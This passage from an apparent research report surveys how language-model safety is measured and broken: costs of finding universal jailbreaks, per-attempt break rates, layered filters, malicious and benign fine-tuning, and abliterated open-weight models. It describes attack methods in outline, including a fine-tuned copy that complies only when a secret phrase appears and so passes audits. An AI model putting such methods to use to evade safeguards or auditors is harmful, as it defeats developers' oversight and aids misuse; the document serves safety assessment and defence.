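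As with o4-mini, an average over methods can hide a serious weakness. If each method counts equally, a model that fully resists 30 of the 31 and gives way completely to the last one scores 97. The differences between methods are large in practice. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026) reports that, within a single class of multi-turn attack, success rates differ between models by 80 to 89 percentage points. An average over all the classes conceals most of that. (Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.)

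GPT-5 is an example of how little tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks may predict about attacks after release. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that the model scored about the same as its predecessors when OpenAI tested it on StrongREJECT, and that OpenAI reported some 5,000 hours of red-teaming. Within a day of the release in August 2025, at least three outside groups said they had jailbroken it and obtained instructions for incendiary or explosive devices. Two of them used a few turns of conversation, building on the model's earlier answers. At least some of the information was hardly secret, so these jailbreaks are better evidence that the safeguards failed than that an attacker gained much.

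### The price of a universal jailbreak

Someone who wants help with a whole project needs many answers, so a trick that works on one request is worth much less to them than a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested models for FAR.AI in June and July 2026 and estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

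The team prepared 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, that are harmful whatever their stated purpose. The other half make their harmful purpose plain. The team wrote most of the requests with a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They rated the technical ones with other open-weight models because proprietary models often refused.

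The team built its attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand. To save money, the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and then on another 24, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half at either stage. The team then tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

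An answer counted as a success only if three automatic checks found that it helped with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. This standard is stricter than StrongREJECT's because it requires particular content as well as a general impression of quality. But the team didn't test whether the details were accurate.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spend per universal jailbreak, random search |
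|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |

Without a jailbreak, all four models looked safe. The team sent every request ten times in plain form and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies passed the checks. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Even on this strict count, Grok's safety score S is 0.96 and the other three score above 0.99. Under a universal jailbreak, the score in the affected domain, S_J, is 0.25 or lower. Gemini's score in chemistry, for example, falls from 1.00 to at most 0.25. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same overall S but very different results under attack, so S could not have been used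 to tell them apart.

The combinations the red-teamer chose were universal against Grok 77% of the time, about twelve times as often as random ones. Across Gemini and Grok, the domains where random attacks succeeded most often were nearly always those where expert attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.93). A developer may therefore be able to find where its safeguards are weak with a simple random search, though this badly understates how weak they are.

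The lowest price, $24, is for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This is the money spent on that domain divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found there. A real attacker would stop at the first one and would gain little from a dozen variants of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first success, and they corrected for near-duplicates. By this method, Grok costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini between $307 and $581.

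Both methods rank the models in the same order, as the team points out, but they rank Grok's domains differently. Cyber is the cheapest domain to break by simple division, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains in the attacker model, so the $24 figure is poor evidence that Grok is weakest in cyber. An ordinary person could afford either amount, but both cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

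The announcement also states that $58 was enough to draw harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The full results are less sweeping, since neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The expert attacks found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a security company's monthly ranking, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in August, which gives some support for the order but not for the prices.

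### When a search finds nothing

If a share q of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. Finding none therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with anything from no universal jailbreaks of this kind to hundreds of thousands.

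The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. It is a lower limit, at 95% confidence, on what an attacker would spend on this kind of search if there is anything to find. It doesn't apply to other kinds of search. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

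Other evidence makes it unlikely that the two models are impossible to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic put the model back into general use on July 1, after the problem was dealt with, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. FAR.AI's "none found" result is consistent with a successful repair, but the June restriction shows that someone had recently jailbroken the model.

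Errors by the judge could also hide jailbreaks. Members of the FAR.AI team labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the automatic checks. After they had reviewed the disagreements, the false alarm rate was 2.3%, but the checks had missed 23.6% of the real successes. With the earlier formula for judge error, a jailbreak that truly works on 90% of requests would show a measured rate of

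0.90 × (1 − 0.236) + 0.10 × 0.023 ≈ 0.69,

and so fail the 75% test. It would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75% on average. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. For the stronger developers this matters less, since the team read 100 answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successes that the judge had overlooked.

Franco (2026) had the opposite concern, that single judges report too many successes. When he tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of jailbreak, he therefore counted a success only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. A single judge can overcount or undercount successes depending on how strict its criteria are, which makes success rates from different studies hard to compare.

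### Measuring robustness in expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours to find, about 40 times as long.

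Once the experts had found them, the two attacks worked about equally well. S_J under the best known attack would therefore be similar for both models, and would not reflect the 40-fold difference in the skill and patience needed to find the attacks. The institute also found that its jailbreaks produced policy-breaking information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

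The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of models in one of the best-defended domains. The UK AI Security Institute found much slower progress in other domains and for some other developers. The figure also depends on what was already public. The expert looked up a weakness in 10 minutes that someone had spent time developing, and the 7-hour jailbreak would take minutes to reuse if its method leaked before the developer fixed it.

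The institute found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The effort developers had put into defences mattered more.

### Break rates and repeated attempts

A third way to express robustness is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes this break rate in chemistry and biology for 54 models, using both single messages and longer conversations. In its November 2026 tests, the biology rates were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Chemistry rates were slightly lower.

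Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the findings. It developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA, which also makes models, but those 12 cover other subjects. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

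Repeated attempts can make a break likely even when the break rate is only 1.4%. For GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, the earlier formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, puts the chance of at least one break in 100 attempts at 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

| Model | Break rate per attempt, chemistry | Chance of a break in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
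| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% | About 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | About 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | Over 99% | About 12 |

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when given 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, close to the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. The attackers and the tests differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

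Attempts are not independent, however, and assuming that they are can cause a large error. Suppose that 2% of all pairings of an attack with a request succeed 70% of the time and the other 98% never succeed. The average break rate is then 1.4%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. An attacker who tries a new random pairing each time has a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the attacker instead repeats one random pairing 100 times, the chance is only 2%, because the pairing has to be one of the few that can work.

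The formula therefore overstates the danger from anyone who keeps resending much the same prompt. FAR.AI's results fit this, since trying each of 360 plain requests ten times got only one answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The totals Gray Swan lists alongside its November challenge also suggest that breaks come in clusters. It counts 4,508 red-teamers and 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, with a break rate of 2.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, almost anyone who made 200 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had at least one break, and they averaged 133 each. The page doesn't list attempts per person, so part of the reason may be that most participants gave up after a few tries. The rest would come from differences in skill and in the models they attacked.

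A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so for them the formula probably errs the other way. A developer can reduce k by monitoring accounts and banning people who keep trying. This is harder when attackers spread their attempts over several accounts or several developers' models.

An attacker may also need far more than one successful break. If a project requires answers to 20 requests and each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, each answer takes about 71 attempts on average, and the whole project takes more than 1,400. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the project takes about 27. An assessor can therefore learn more about the risk of serious misuse from the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak than from the chance of a single break.

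### How much filters contribute

An input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning or its activations, which may reveal a harmful answer that looks innocent because the attacker asked for it in code.

Layered safeguards help because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose a jailbreak gets the model to comply 60% of the time, and an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of such attacks. If their misses are independent, the overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.6%. If both filters miss the same attacks because the same disguise fools them, the rate is 6%. Filters that work in different ways therefore protect better than copies of the same filter. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a filter weaker than the model it protects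 may fail to read a language or code that the model understands.

FAR.AI recorded how often the service blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything, which gives a rare view of input filters at work. The table shows the average of the two halves of the request set, along with the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak from the attacker model.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
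|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 | 1% |
| Biological | 99% | None found | 82% | None found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 | 88% |

Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. Gemini and Grok resisted the random search only in biology, the one domain where their services blocked most requests. Their safety training presumably covered the other domains too, since both models refused nearly all the plain requests there, but rewording the requests got past it. This contrast is the study's best evidence that filters, and not just refusals, stopped the attacks.

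These block rates are for plain requests, and a filter may miss disguised ones. Grok's service blocked 39% of chemistry requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break in the attacker model, so its partial filter seems to have added little protection. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking in chemistry even though its service blocked almost no requests at the input. Either its safety training was strong enough or later filters caught the answers, but a test through the developer's service can't show which.

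Simple protections outside a model's weights can greatly change its safety score. SC Media reports that the security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5. The model scored 13.6% for safety when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) contained no safety instructions. It scored 57.1% with a basic set of them, a few lines of text that a business may or may not include.

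A test of the bare model can therefore make a closed service look much less safe than it is, and a test of the service can make the model look safer than it would be without the service's filters. Fable 5's service stopped all 360 plain requests before the model could answer, so its perfect plain score doesn't measure how often the model itself would refuse. An assessor needs S and S_J for the whole service to judge misuse by ordinary users, and both scores without filters to judge an open-weight model or a leak of the weights.

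## Malicious fine-tuning: how far safety falls when the weights change

With a jailbreak, an attacker has to disguise every request, and the developer can block the disguise once it becomes known. Someone who has fine-tuned a model to stop refusing can simply ask in plain words. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training this takes. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune. (Qi also led the 2024 work on shallow safety alignment.)

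The team fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested it on 330 different requests, spread over 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5, the score for fully complying with the request.

| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
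|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

If only responses rated 5 count as unsafe, fine-tuning on ten examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety score from 0.98 (S) to 0.11 (S_F). OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates to the weights.

The exact percentages depend on the judge. Four of the researchers rated 400 answers and measured their agreement with GPT-4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.79 for separating harmful answers from harmless ones, but 0.54 on the full five-point scale, so the share of answers scored 5 is less certain than the collapse in safety. A poor judge could have missed the collapse almost completely, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only about 10% of the answers from the fine-tuned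 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why ten examples were enough

Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo safety training that used thousands or even millions, partly because fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens the model currently gives the lowest probability. It raises the probability of each token in the example answers. If the model gives a token probability p, the error on that token is −ln p, and the push on the token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. At the opening of a harmful answer, where safety training may have cut p to 0.001, the push is 0.999, almost the largest possible, compared with only 0.2 later in the answer, where p might be 0.8.

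The first few updates therefore mainly weaken the model's habit of opening with a refusal. Models tend to open refusals in much the same way whatever the subject, so weakening the habit on ten requests weakens it on others too. This fits Qi and colleagues' conclusion that safety training makes relatively superficial changes, although they did not look inside the models in their experiment to check.

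The same reasoning may explain why most general ability survived. Brief training on a narrow set of examples is unlikely to change much about how a model does arithmetic or summarises a contract. After the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46. On seven legal tasks, it improved at three and got worse at four. The largest drop was noticeable, from 70.9% to 59.8%.

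### Later and larger models

Newer models did no better. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, not the full 671-billion-weight model. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every request on StrongREJECT, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80%.

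A StrongREJECT score that high requires detailed answers as well as few refusals. The team looked for kinds of request that the R1 model still consistently refused and found none. The request it refused most often still got seven answers across more than 30 versions of the attack. FAR.AI, the group behind the work, reported later that year in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 also reached harmfulness scores close to 100% after malicious fine-tuning.

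In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each attack they tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by no more than a tenth. Under their worst attacks, all 21 models had StrongREJECT scores above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering. The models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no such training had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

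Larger models were no better protected in a smaller follow-up. Under one form of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. Attackers also don't seem to need more data than they did in 2023. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 0.70 for Gemma-2-2B and to between 0.72 and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost its refusals in much the same way.

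All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what a closed service would let through today. The largest open-weight models are also mostly untested. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. He adds that nobody outside the developer knows how well K2's successor, the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3, would resist.

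Developers of major open-weight models rarely publish attempts to strip their own safeguards. Hadley says he knows of none, but there is at least one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI brought the refusal rate of its open-weight model gpt-oss close to zero while keeping its benchmark ability.

### What a closed service can do

A company that offers fine-tuning keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers upload their data, the company trains a private copy of the model, and the customers use that copy through the company's service. The company can therefore try to stop an attack at several points, but the published tests show that attacks can get past most of them.

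The developer can screen the training data. In 2023, OpenAI's screening let through all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Better screening was possible, because GPT-4 gave every example the highest harmfulness rating when the team asked it to judge them. But the team also wrote ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them, and neither GPT-4 nor any of the screening tools they tried flagged these. Training on them still raised the harmfulness rate from 0 to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Two years later, Anthropic's screening appears to have blocked the first dataset that Murphy and colleagues tried but not the second, and Google's service did not block harmful data before training.

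A developer can also add examples of refusals to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. This is a large improvement for little effort, but the rate is still about 13 times what it was before fine-tuning.

Testing the fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it seems the most direct check, and it works if the attacker hasn't planned for the test. Qi and colleagues trained one copy to comply only when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate on the ordinary benchmark was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, so an auditor would probably have passed it. The rate rose to 63.3% when the phrase was added. Any fixed list of test requests has this weakness, because the auditor doesn't know the phrase.

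Filters on the model's answers don't depend on its weights, so they are a more promising defence against malicious fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, and they criticised the companies for not having one. They expected more sophisticated attacks to get past such a filter.

As a last resort, the developer of a closed model can delete the fine-tuned copy, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models. In the published tests, closed models ended up about as unsafe as open-weight ones, so S_F hardly distinguishes them. They differ in how long the damage lasts and how many people can use the result, which safety scores don't measure.

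### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these controls is available for an open-weight model. The developer doesn't see the training data, can't test the result and can't withdraw access. As Hossain and colleagues point out, any defence that operates during or after fine-tuning depends on somebody controlling the fine-tuning. For open weights, only protection built into the model before release can help. A licence can require whoever modifies the model to run safety tests, but a person who wants a harmful model will ignore it.

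People can also use models that someone else has already modified. Many of the modified models in circulation are "abliterated", meaning that someone has edited the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. The technique builds on the discovery of the refusal direction and doesn't require any harmful training data. It isn't strictly fine-tuning, but for an assessor the outcome is the same, because the modified model no longer refuses.

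Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The report, which WYSU (2026) also carried in late May, says that removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has become far easier in recent months. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, found that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss had appeared since its release. A broader study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), used 8,608 repositories to examine how people alter and redistribute open-weight models.

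These counts show that stripped models are easy to get, but they are a poor guide to how many people use them or why. One popular model may account for dozens of entries in slightly different formats, and counts from public websites miss private copies. Some users may just be tired of models that refuse harmless questions, though there is some evidence of criminal use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies uncensored models that support criminal services, and it describes finding such models at scale as the biggest obstacle to research on them.

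The copies in circulation seem to work as advertised. Hadley's organisation included two of them in a test of 27 models on terrorism-related requests, using plain questions with no jailbreaks or second attempts. The two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. Each model gave only about 90 of the nearly 2,500 answers, but that is enough to detect a difference this large.

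### What still limits an attacker

Changing a model's weights costs little. The Combating Terrorism Center article cites 2023 work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model to about 1% on a single graphics card, for less than $200. Running the largest models is harder. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Hadley regards this as a logistical barrier that would disappear once someone with enough hardware offered a copy stripped of its safeguards as an online service. Users would then not need the hardware to run the model or the skill to modify it.

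Skill still matters for whoever makes the first copy, mainly because careless training can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Most of the questions offer ten choices, so guessing would score about 10%. The model had therefore lost more than four-fifths of its margin over guessing. Part of a drop like this can come from failing to give answers in the required format, but such a model would still be of little use to someone seeking expert help.

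Murphy and colleagues had the same problem with one version of their 70-billion-weight R1 model. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers had become much worse, even though a harmfulness score of over 93% and a refusal rate of only 1.7% made it look like their most successful attack. It was less dangerous than a lower-scoring version, which they reported instead.

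Training on data that evades screening may also reduce a model's ability more than training on openly harmful data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score fell to 6.62 after training on the ten examples with no openly harmful content, compared with 7.46 after the 100 harmful ones. But the training on the ten examples also ran for longer, which could explain some of the difference.

An attacker who checks for lost ability can avoid most of it. All 21 models in TamperBench became highly harmful under at least one attack that lowered their ability score by no more than a tenth. The real losses may be slightly larger. TamperBench measured ability on 560 questions, so for a model that gets 45% of them right, a tenth of its score is only about 25 questions. Some variants can stay within the limit by luck, and choosing the most harmful of those that pass will favour some of these. A model with a somewhat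 larger loss would still be capable.

These figures measure general ability. FAR.AI separately measures the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between a released model and a copy with its safeguards removed, and reports that this gap is growing.

### Whether the starting score predicts the final one

It would be convenient if a model with a higher safety score also kept more of its safety under attack, because an assessor could then use S to rank open-weight models. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, provide a simple check. They fine-tuned five small models on 300 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate before and after. Converted to safety scores, the results are:

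| Model | S before | S_F after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The starting scores differ by nine points and the final ones by about one, which is within the margin of error. The models that looked safest lost the most because they started higher and all ended at about the same score. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation, and an attack this strong could hide real differences by pushing every model to the bottom of the scale. Still, the results show that such an attack can erase a lead of several points in S.

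TamperBench covers a wider range of starting points. Mistral-7B-Instruct was already answering many harmful requests before any attack, with a StrongREJECT score of 0.64, and its worst score after an attack was 0.90. The other undefended models of its size had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90, including Llama models that had been through substantial safety training. That training made a large difference to S but almost none to the result of the worst attack.

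The combined effect of the training a developer adds to a base model, including safety training, also varies between model families. In the Qwen3 family, the finished models were slightly harder to corrupt than their base models. For the 4-billion-weight version, the average harmfulness score over the malicious attacks was 0.76 for the finished model and 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models usually ended up more harmful than their base models, because they refused about as often after the attacks but wrote better answers when they complied. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore also help people who remove its safeguards.

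Models may differ more under lighter attacks. After training on ten examples, Llama-2 gave fully harmful answers to 50.0% of requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. But Llama-2 had started with the better score, the two companies' training procedures differed, and another 40 examples brought Llama-2 to 80.3%. A difference like that might matter for a closed service that limits how much customers can train, but someone with a downloaded copy can keep training until the difference disappears.

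The final score, like the starting score, depends on the benchmark. When Goel and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on five benchmarks, the average harmfulness score ranged from 0.31 on one to 0.85 on another. An S_F from a single benchmark may therefore overstate or understate the loss of safety on the requests that matter most to an assessor, so the test after the attack should cover the same kinds of harm as the risk assessment.

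## Fine-tuning on ordinary data: safety lost without intent

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to weaken its safety. To measure how their training affects it, Qi and colleagues extended their 2023 experiments to Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They trained on each dataset once, then tested the models with the same 330 harmful requests and the same judge as before. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images.

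| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. The safety score fell by between 0.12 and 0.26, much less than the 0.80 to 0.90 that the models lost after 100 harmful examples. Refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others in both models and with every dataset, so an average understates the damage in those areas. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports a loss of safety after training on harmless audio.

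### Mathematics, code and other specialist data

Companies usually fine-tune on something narrower than Alpaca. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the Llama 2 7B base model their own safety training, using 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned separate copies on three tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over three benchmarks, was 66.0% after school maths problems, 46.4% after Python coding and 6.2% after labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers use the term "attack success rate" even though nobody is attacking the model here. The rate before fine-tuning was probably close to zero, because copies trained with safety-preserving methods ended up below 1%.

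The maths result is less alarming when compared with Qi and colleagues' 2024 work, in which Meta's own safety-trained version of the same model had an attack success rate of only 3.3% after training on school maths problems. The benchmarks and judges differ, but such a large gap is more likely due to Meta's safety training being far more thorough than training on 10,000 examples.

The same caution applies to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which also tests a model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. The attack success rate on this Llama 3.1 model rose from 0 to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. So 100 examples, which a small business could collect in an afternoon, were enough to cause nearly all the damage. Yet when another team trained Meta's finished version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, its average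 harmfulness rose only from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale of 1 to 5. Experiments on models that researchers safety-trained themselves are useful for studying causes, but they probably exaggerate how much safety a commercial model would lose.

In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used finished models from three developers. They asked each model 5,000 plain harmful questions and another 5,000 with jailbreaks added. The table gives the percentage of questions that drew an unsafe answer.

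| Training data | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, jailbreaks | Mistral, plain | Mistral, jailbreaks | Qwen2, plain | Qwen2, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 93.8 | 4.1 | 86.5 |
| Medicine | 15.3 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 88.1 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 73.4 | 29.8 | 99.2 | 3.2 | 90.8 |
| Science and technology | 3.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 98.2 | 5.6 | 87.8 |
| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 92.8 | 4.4 | 79.3 |

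After training on code, Llama 3 answered plain questions as safely as before but was twice as easy to jailbreak. A company that reran only an ordinary safety benchmark would have found no change. The effect also depends on which model is trained on which data. The science dataset made Llama 3 slightly safer on plain questions but nearly tripled Mistral's rate of unsafe answers. The culture dataset made Llama 3 safer against both plain questions and jailbreaks.

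### Forgetting and unfamiliar answers

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Elasticity and shallow alignment would both make refusals especially easy to forget. Alssum and colleagues found that methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals, which supports this explanation. Some of these methods are weaker evidence because they mix safety examples into the new training, which would restore refusals whatever had removed them. Better evidence comes from a method that uses no safety examples and only keeps the model's internal activations close to their earlier values. It held the attack success rate below 5% on all three tasks.

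Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the harm depends on the content of the data or comes from any further training. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with answers the model had written itself. Training on these did far less damage than training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore comes mostly from something in the original answers that is new to the model, not from further training itself.

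The new element may be the style of the answers as much as the knowledge in them. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers in three of their datasets as neatly itemised text with the same meaning. Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers to plain questions was 4.5% with the rewritten medical data, compared with 15.3% with the original. Li and colleagues conclude that models prefer this format. But Fraser and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that examples with lists and bullet points tend to do the most harm. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written. The rewriting model was a Llama, so it may have made the answers more like Llama 3's own as well as tidier. That resemblance can't fully explain the result, because the rewritten science data helped Mistral too.

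Li and colleagues also found that thousands of answers in the culture dataset described the speaker as an AI. When they changed the format of these answers but kept the descriptions, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of plain questions, compared with 39.3% without the descriptions. Such phrases may trigger the refusals that the model learned to give as an AI assistant during safety training.

### Similarity, drift and a score for each example

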